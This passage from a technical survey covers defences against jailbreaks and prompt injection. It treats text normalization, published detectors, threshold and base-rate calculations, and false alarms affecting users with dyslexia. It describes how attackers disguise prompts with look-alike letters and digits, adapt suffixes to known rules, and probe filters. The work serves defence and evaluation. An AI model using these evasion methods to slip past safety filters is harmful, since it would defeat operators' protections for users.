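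A prompt marked for review can go to a slower check, such as Adversarial Suffix Filtering or a large local model. The program doesn't block a prompt just because it is odd or ungrammatical, so a user with an unusual message waits a little longer but can still get an answer.

The following harmless sentence contains five alterations. The dot marks an invisible character, and the last letter of the first word is Cyrillic.

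| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | ple·asе s3nd thereport todya |
| Remove invisible characters | pleasе s3nd thereport todya |
| Apply NFKC | pleasе s3nd thereport todya |
| Fold look-alike letters | please s3nd thereport todya |
| Decode hidden text | please s3nd thereport todya |
| Map digits to letters | please send thereport todya |
| Restore word boundaries | please send the report todya |
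| Correct spelling | please send the report today |

NFKC and the decoding step leave "s3nd" and "thereport" unchanged. The program then replaces the digit in "s3nd" because "send" is a dictionary word, and it splits "thereport" into "the report" because that split is more probable.

The segmenter runs before the spelling corrector, so it might split the misspelling "todya" into "tod ya" if it tries to divide every unknown string. Both "tod" and "ya" occur in web text, so the spelling corrector would then have nothing to correct. To prevent this, the program can compare the scores of the split and the spelling correction before it divides a string.

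Suppose "today" makes up one in 4,000 words and people swap its last two letters one time in 1,000. Reading "todya" as a misspelling of "today" then scores 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If "tod" makes up one in a million words and "ya" one in 50,000, splitting "todya" into those two words scores only 2 × 10⁻¹¹, even without a penalty for the missing space. The segmenter therefore leaves "todya" for the spelling corrector.

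The order can also cause errors when two disguises affect the same word. In "ther3port", the program would not replace the digit, because "thereport" is not a dictionary word. A developer can relax the rule to also accept strings that the segmenter can divide into common words. This repairs more disguised text, but it also makes the program more likely to change a product code or file name.

The original sentence has 28 characters and probably about 11 tokens, or 2.5 characters per token, which is below the threshold of 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer, so `odd_before` is true. The restored sentence has 5.6 characters per token and ordinary wording, so `odd_after` is false. The grammar checker finds no errors of the selected kinds, the guard should classify both versions as safe, and the main model receives "pleasе s3nd thereport todya".

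How much each repair helps depends on the guard. PromptGuard 2 ignores spaces, so restoring word boundaries cannot change its output, although the spelling and grammar checks still need those boundaries. Restoring them could help more with a guard that keeps the spaces.

If the repairs take 10 milliseconds, two runs of a small guard take 40 in total, and the perplexity model takes 50, the pipeline adds about 100 milliseconds, not counting LanguageTool. The guard does not need LanguageTool's results, so the two can run at the same time. An operator could also start without the perplexity model and LanguageTool and add them only if the simpler checks miss too much.

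### A four-layer system on a laptop

Several researchers have tested local systems that include some of these parts. In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) tested a filter on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory and no separate graphics card. The filter searches the prompt for known attack patterns, compares the prompt's embedding with those of known attacks, and runs a toxicity classifier. A fourth layer uses uncertain cases to update the filter.

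The filter detected 83% of attacks on average, wrongly flagged 5% of 400 harmless prompts and took 15.4 milliseconds per prompt. Calculating the prompt's features took 5.8 milliseconds, more than any other step. The timings don't list the toxicity classifier separately, so the total may not include it.

For disguised attacks, the detection rate was 85% and the false positive rate was 7%. The formula for this category checks for three signs: a run of at least 20 characters that could be Base64, separate accent marks, and a word of three or more capital letters. The score is the share of these signs that the prompt contains, and the threshold is 0.30, so one sign is enough to flag the prompt.

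If the filter follows this formula exactly, it flags "Please send the NASA report today" because of the capitals. It also flags "pleasesendthereporttoday", because 24 letters in a row fit the pattern for Base64. But the sentence in the worked example scores zero despite its five alterations, because it has none of the three signs. The other layers might still catch a harmful request disguised in the same way, but the filter does not restore the altered words.

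The detection rates may also be overestimates. Onitiju and Vakilinia collected attacks from websites and wrote variants to expand them to 10,000 prompts. They chose the weights of the formulas using 2,000 prompts, which they describe as a fifth of the training data. This suggests that the training data and the test prompts came from the same collection. Among harmless prompts, the false positive rate was 12% for those about role-playing games and 2% for requests to write code.

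### A word-counting classifier

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built around a much simpler classifier. The classifier weights each word or short phrase by how often it occurs in the prompt and how rare it is elsewhere, then adds up the evidence for and against an attack. The researchers trained it on more than 28,000 prompts and report 93.4% accuracy on over 2,000 others.

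Rao and colleagues' classifier blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks (96.5%). It passed 87.0% of harmless prompts and wrongly blocked the other 13%. The paper reports the 96.5% as specificity and presents it as evidence that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. But the paper defines a harmless prompt as the positive case, so its specificity is the share of attacks blocked.

The same mistake affects the comparison with ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. Under the paper's definitions, ShieldGemma accepted 98% of harmless prompts and blocked fewer than 5% of attacks, but the paper describes it as blocking most prompts.

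Rao and colleagues also combined the word-counting classifier with a database of known attacks and two neural classifiers. 51 attacks got past this combination, and none succeeded against the open model gpt-oss-20b. But without the word-counting classifier, 719 attacks got past and only 15 succeeded, so the model resisted nearly all of them without that classifier's help.

The combination took an average of 47 seconds, compared with 450 seconds for one that used ShieldGemma and three other tools. The paper defines these figures as the time to evaluate a prompt. Counting words should take milliseconds, so the 47 seconds may include other work. If it applies to one prompt, the system is far too slow for a chatbot.

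The way the classifier prepares text makes it vulnerable to disguises. It removes punctuation, common words such as "the", and every word that contains anything other than letters. In "pl3ase s3nd the r3port t0day", every word except "the" contains a digit, so nothing is left to classify. Restoring the letters before this step would let the classifier use the words. Rao and colleagues also describe a separate scanner that searches for invisible characters and look-alikes, but they did not include it in the combinations whose speed they measured.

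### Large local models as judges

A large local model can judge a prompt's meaning without special training. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) compares two ways of using such a model to detect prompt injections. In the first, the model judges the prompt directly. In the second, one copy of the model argues that the prompt is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides.

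The table shows the share of attacks caught in a sample of 5,000 from an email contest, and the share of 330 harmless prompts accepted. The harmless prompts were hard to classify because they contained words typical of attacks.

| Model | Method | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Direct | 95.7% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | With arguments | 73.8% | 73.6% |
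| Llama 3.3 8B | Direct | 59.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | With arguments | 14.9% | 94.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Direct | 17.4% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | With arguments | 25.6% | 99.1% |

No combination did well on both measures. The arguments usually made the model accept more harmless prompts, but they also made two of the three models accept many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski adjusted the instructions using only Gemma, which may have disadvantaged the other two models.

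These models can take several seconds per prompt on a local machine. Sentinel, a classifier with 395 million parameters, takes about 0.02 seconds. It scored 97.6% on a benchmark from Qualifire, which also developed Sentinel, while the best large model scored 76.0%. The benchmark may favour Qualifire's own classifier, but the difference in speed alone makes a small classifier the better choice for checking every prompt. A large model is more practical for the few prompts that the pipeline marks for review.

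None of these three systems contains a grammar checker or a word segmenter, so their results cannot predict how well the whole pipeline would work. Researchers have measured several of its parts separately, but mistakes in one step can affect the next, as "todya" illustrates. An operator could test the pipeline by running the same guard on the same prompts with and without the restored copy, then adding the grammar checker as a separate step to see whether it catches anything the guard missed.

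## False alarms, thresholds and attackers who adapt

The pipeline in the previous section depends on several limits, such as the maximum number of grammar errors and the maximum perplexity it allows. If the operator sets these limits too strictly, the program blocks honest users, and if they are too loose, it lets attacks through.

### Turning a score into an action

A program can respond in four ways to a prompt that scores above a threshold, and each causes harm when it is the wrong choice.

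| Action | If the prompt was harmless | If the prompt was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The user gets no answer | The attacker learns that this version failed |
| Clean it and continue | The model may answer a different question | The attack may survive the cleaning |
| Ask the user to rephrase | The user loses time | The attacker gets another try |
| Send it to a stronger check | The answer comes later and costs more | The stronger check may miss it too |

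*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, compares blocking a prompt with a refusal by the main model. A user can sometimes get past a mistaken refusal by rephrasing the question, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Asking the user to clarify is gentler, but it works only when a user is there to answer. An AI agent that finds a strange sentence in an email cannot ask the sender what it meant.

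The best action depends on how the costs compare. Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, F the cost of blocking a harmless prompt and M the cost of missing an attack. Blocking costs (1 − p) × F on average, and letting the prompt through costs p × M, so blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack does five times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt, the program should block when p, the estimated probability of an attack, is above 1/6, or about 17%. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is about 1%. A recipe assistant and an agent that can transfer money should therefore use the same detector with different thresholds. Estimates of M, the harm from a missed attack, should also account for the fact that the main model may refuse the request anyway.

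A detector's score is not the same as p, even if it runs from 0 to 1. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. A detector they had trained gave 32.1% of them a score of at least 0.9, and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. An operator who blocked every prompt scoring at least 0.9 and reviewed those between 0.1 and 0.9 would block almost a third of these harmless prompts and review only about 5%. Sending the highest-scoring prompts to a different kind of check as well would be safer.

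### The base rate

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, including 1,000 attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | All alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% |

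If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f).

Raising the detection rate hardly reduces the share of alarms that are false. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every attack would raise 10,990 alarms, of which 9.1% would be real. In the first row, there are 11 false alarms for every real one, so blocking on every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt.

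Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their best detector, which had an F1 score of 0.988. If one prompt in ten is an attack, 89.3% of its alarms are real. The share falls to 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000. For a smaller detector with an F1 score of 0.983, the share at one in 1,000 is 3.8%. Tests often contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, which makes both detectors look far more reliable than they would be in use.

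A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real attacks flagged in the first row and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged harmless prompts. This leaves 855 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so 63% are real. The second check also misses 45 attacks, on top of the 100 that the first check missed. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Program code can mislead both a perplexity filter and a count of characters per token, so using one to confirm the other would remove fewer false alarms.

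### Choosing a threshold

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) chooses the detector's threshold from the false positive rate an operator can accept. The detector scores a collection of harmless prompts, and the operator sets the threshold so that only the acceptable share of them reach it. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a target of 0.1%, for example, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

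A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. The next table applies the detection rates of Jacob and colleagues' largest detector, which has 8 billion parameters, to the service with 1,000 attacks in a million prompts.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 52 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 122 | 4,995 | 15% |
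| 0.1% | 65.3% | 347 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 525 | 500 | 49% |

Older and smaller detectors did much worse. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of them caught 20.4% of attacks. Some detectors had no usable threshold that brought the false positive rate down to 0.05%, presumably because too many harmless prompts scored at or near the maximum.

The default threshold is often a poor choice. The first version of PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default of 0.5 and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false positive rate down to about 1%, and the classifier then caught only 12.8% of attacks. Meta had reported catching 71% at the same false positive rate in one evaluation and 21.2% in another. The difference may arise partly because Jacob and colleagues ignored the classifier's separate label for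 jailbreaks. But the range also shows how much a detection rate depends on the test prompts, so operators need to measure it on their own traffic.

Scores that average over all thresholds can be higher for a detector that performs worse at the threshold actually used. On such a measure, PromptGuard scored 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, yet InjecGuard caught more attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that the models with the best average ranking were not always the best under strict limits on false positives.

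A threshold should be tested on different prompts from the ones used to choose it. Jacob and colleagues used the same prompts for both and write that they should have used separate ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents, made the same choice and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

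### Whose prompts raise false alarms

An average can hide large differences between users. Suppose people with dyslexia write 2% of a service's prompts, and a spelling-based filter flags 20% of those but only 0.6% of the others. The overall false positive rate is about 1%, which looks acceptable. But over 20 prompts, a user with dyslexia has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 11% for other users. (These figures are invented and treat each prompt as independent.)

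The users who are wrongly flagged depend on the check. Counting grammar errors is most likely to affect second-language writers and dialect speakers. Pasted code has high perplexity and few characters per token, so filters that use those measures may flag it. A spelling corrector with one dictionary may treat half of a mixed-language message as misspelled. No published study appears to measure how often grammar or perplexity filters for prompts wrongly flag text from any of these groups.

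The nearest evidence comes from tests of detectors for machine-written text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 5.1% of the American essays, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (2026). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector labelled nearly 98% of the Chinese students' essays as machine-written.

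These rates do not carry over to attack filters, because detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity, while attack filters flag high perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) suggests that second-language writers produce more predictable text because they use a narrower range of words and sentence structures. That would help them pass an attack filter, but their spelling and grammar errors would have the opposite effect, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

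Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported a significant gap between native and second-language writers only for texts under 300 words. Most chatbot prompts are shorter than that.

Comparing groups of writers has another problem. The groups may also write about different topics or in different styles, as *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out. It therefore compares detectors' scores for the same document before and after professional editing. A developer could test a prompt filter the same way, by asking an editor to correct prompts from second-language writers without changing their content. If the filter flags more of the originals, the language itself is causing the false alarms.

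Researchers have better data on how often detectors wrongly flag people who write about security. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of 872 prompts on security and related topics from public collections. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught 3.5% of attacks in the main test, but flagged 22.9% of the full set of harmless security prompts.

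Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who invents training examples of dialect or dyslexic writing, instead of collecting real ones, could likewise see little improvement on real text.

One of the detectors wrongly flagged about 25% of legal texts, although the rate varied widely between training runs. It wrongly flagged only 2.9% of code, but it also caught only 43.5% of attacks in the code tests.

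### Unusual form, harmless meaning

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes guard models from the Chinese company Ant Group, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of a similar form. Some of the harmless examples would set off the checks described in earlier sections.

| Unusual form | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Missing spaces | Whatrestaurantsarenearby? |
| Base64 | SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ= ("Hello World") |
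| Digits among letters | An order number, A7B3D |
| Mixed languages | Ayuda me a debug este code. |
| Chinese in Latin letters | ni hao ma ("how are you?") |

The two texts in a pair have the same form but different meanings. Once a program restores the spaces, the guard can classify the question about restaurants as safe.

A prompt's unusual form can still be a reason to look at it more closely. Suppose 30% of attacks and 0.3% of harmless prompts have missing spaces or other alterations. In the service with 1,000 attacks in a million prompts, 300 attacks and 2,997 harmless prompts would look altered. An altered prompt would have a 9% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.1% for prompts in general. That would justify a second check, but in most services it would not be enough to block the prompt.

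The real proportions of harmful and harmless prompts are unknown. The Ant Group benchmark cannot be used to estimate them, because language models generated most of its prompts and it contains almost as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

### What the attacker knows

A defence that works against one attacker may fail against another who knows more about it. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge.

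| Attacker | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Defence-unaware | Nothing about the defence |
| Defence-aware | That a defence checks or changes prompts, but not its rules |
| Rule-aware | The exact rules, so the attacker can adjust the attack to them |

A word segmenter may be enough to stop a defence-unaware attacker, such as someone who removes spaces because this once misled a filter. A defence-aware attacker will expect some kind of cleaning and try something else. A rule-aware attacker can test each version of a text on a private copy of the defence and submit only those that pass.

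Reš and colleagues' defence inserts punctuation at fixed relative positions in every prompt, to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. They tested it on 33 models with 22 kinds of attack. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful request. The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the average quality of answers to 1,120 harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

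None of the attackers in this test knew about the defence, and the harmless prompts were short questions from Quora. Reš and colleagues do not claim protection against an attacker who knows the rules. They cite research in which adaptive attacks mostly had success rates above 95% against perplexity filters and a similar defence that randomly changes the prompt.

Keeping the rules secret helps only for a while. Many components of a local pipeline are free to download, so an attacker can build a similar one. Attackers also learn something about the rules from every blocked prompt. An operator can slow this learning by showing the same short message for every block and limiting how often one account can try again, but should still assume that some attackers will work out the rules.

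### Fluent attacks and new encodings

Fluent attacks have no surface errors, so their scores can have the same distribution as those of harmless prompts. In that case, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts will catch only 1% of fluent attacks. If half of all attacks were fluent, a detector that catches 90% of disguised attacks at this threshold would catch only about 45% of all attacks. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate for fluent attacks and the false alarm rate equally.

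Decoding has a different limit, which is that each rule reverses one kind of encoding and there are far more encodings than anyone could list. A program can try all 25 ways of shifting the letters along the alphabet, but there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways of rearranging it. People can also combine codes or make up new ones.

An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the main model can interpret it, which leaves far fewer encodings to choose from. But better models may be able to interpret more of them, so an operator who installs a new main model should test the old filter again. Even with the same model, rules can be much less effective against new attacks, as Khan and P's test showed.

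Adversarial suffixes are just as varied. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, calculate that a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Most would have no effect, but the effective ones need not share a visible pattern. Du and colleagues conclude that rules for recognising suffixes will remain brittle, so they retrain the main model to make the search for a suffix tend to fail or leave recognisable traces. An operator who rents a model over a network usually cannot retrain it in this way.

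### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it does not enforce that definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ruled out the first cause in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* by defining an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid the word "purple", then added one of three defences that act on the prompt. The attacker knew the defence and had full access to the models. The table shows the share of answers without "purple", given as the range across the three models.

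| Defence | Ordinary questions | Suffixes made without regard to the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Adding examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Paraphrasing and the perplexity filter looked almost perfect until the attacker adapted. The experiment did not include spelling correction or word segmentation, and the perplexity filter scored only the whole prompt, so a windowed filter might have done better. Kim and colleagues argue that a check on the prompt can only estimate what the answer will contain, and that an attacker can always exploit the difference between the estimate and the actual answer. Their argument also applies to the untested methods, since none of them examines the answer.

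A program that searches each answer for "purple" solves this problem completely, but real definitions of harm are harder to check. When Kim and colleagues used a classifier from a well-known safety benchmark to filter answers, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading questions. An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer, as in the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and the operator would then need to decode the output as well.

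Defenders of checks that need little computation can reply that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. It may stop people who copy old attacks from the internet, and it can make others spend more time. Kim and colleagues report some evidence of attacks taking longer, although it concerns training the model rather than checking prompts. The automated search for a suffix needed 100 steps against one original model, more than 500 after training and 2,300 after further training on attacks. But the search still succeeded, and one person can share the result with many others.

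Kim and colleagues also see a role for prompt checks alongside an output filter. If the prompt check stops some attacks early, the system wastes less time producing answers that the filter will reject.

Repeated alarms may be more useful to the operator than any single block. If a filter catches 80% of an attacker's attempts, the attacker will trigger an average of four alarms before one attempt passes. An honest user with a 1% false positive rate has only about a 0.004% chance of triggering four or more alarms in 20 prompts. But a person should review the prompts before the operator suspends an account, because the user with dyslexia in the earlier example, whose false positive rate is 20%, would have a 59% chance.

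### What a fair test needs

A test should include disguises that the developers did not use when building the defence. Shire and Kim's best detector caught 98.7% of attacks with look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters, but its training data contained all three kinds of alteration. PromptGuard 2, which they had not trained on these data, caught 32.4% at its standard setting. It caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the main test, so the disguises may not have been the main reason it missed so many. Testing each attack in both plain and disguised form would show how much the disguise matters.

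The harmless prompts should come from real users and include code, quotations, several languages and hurried typing. Researchers should set the threshold on other data, then report the false positive rate separately for each kind of prompt, with the users' consent if this requires personal information such as a diagnosis. For agents, they should also count the tasks with at least one false alarm, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does, because an agent may read dozens of texts to complete one task.

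The attacker in the test should know the filter's rules and have a stated budget, such as a number of attempts or hours. Without a stated budget, a low success rate may only mean that the researchers stopped early. Researchers should also check whether the main model gives an answer useful to the attacker, since an attack that passes the filter but confuses the model does no harm.

Researchers need to test the repair steps separately and together. A pipeline with five steps has 32 possible combinations, but 12 are enough to begin with: no repairs, each step alone, all steps except one, and all five. Running the same prompts through each version shows which step makes the difference. If two steps each recover 30 of 100 disguised attacks, the pair could recover between 30 and 60, or more if one repair makes the other possible. The pair could also recover fewer than 30 if one step damages text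 that the other would have repaired.
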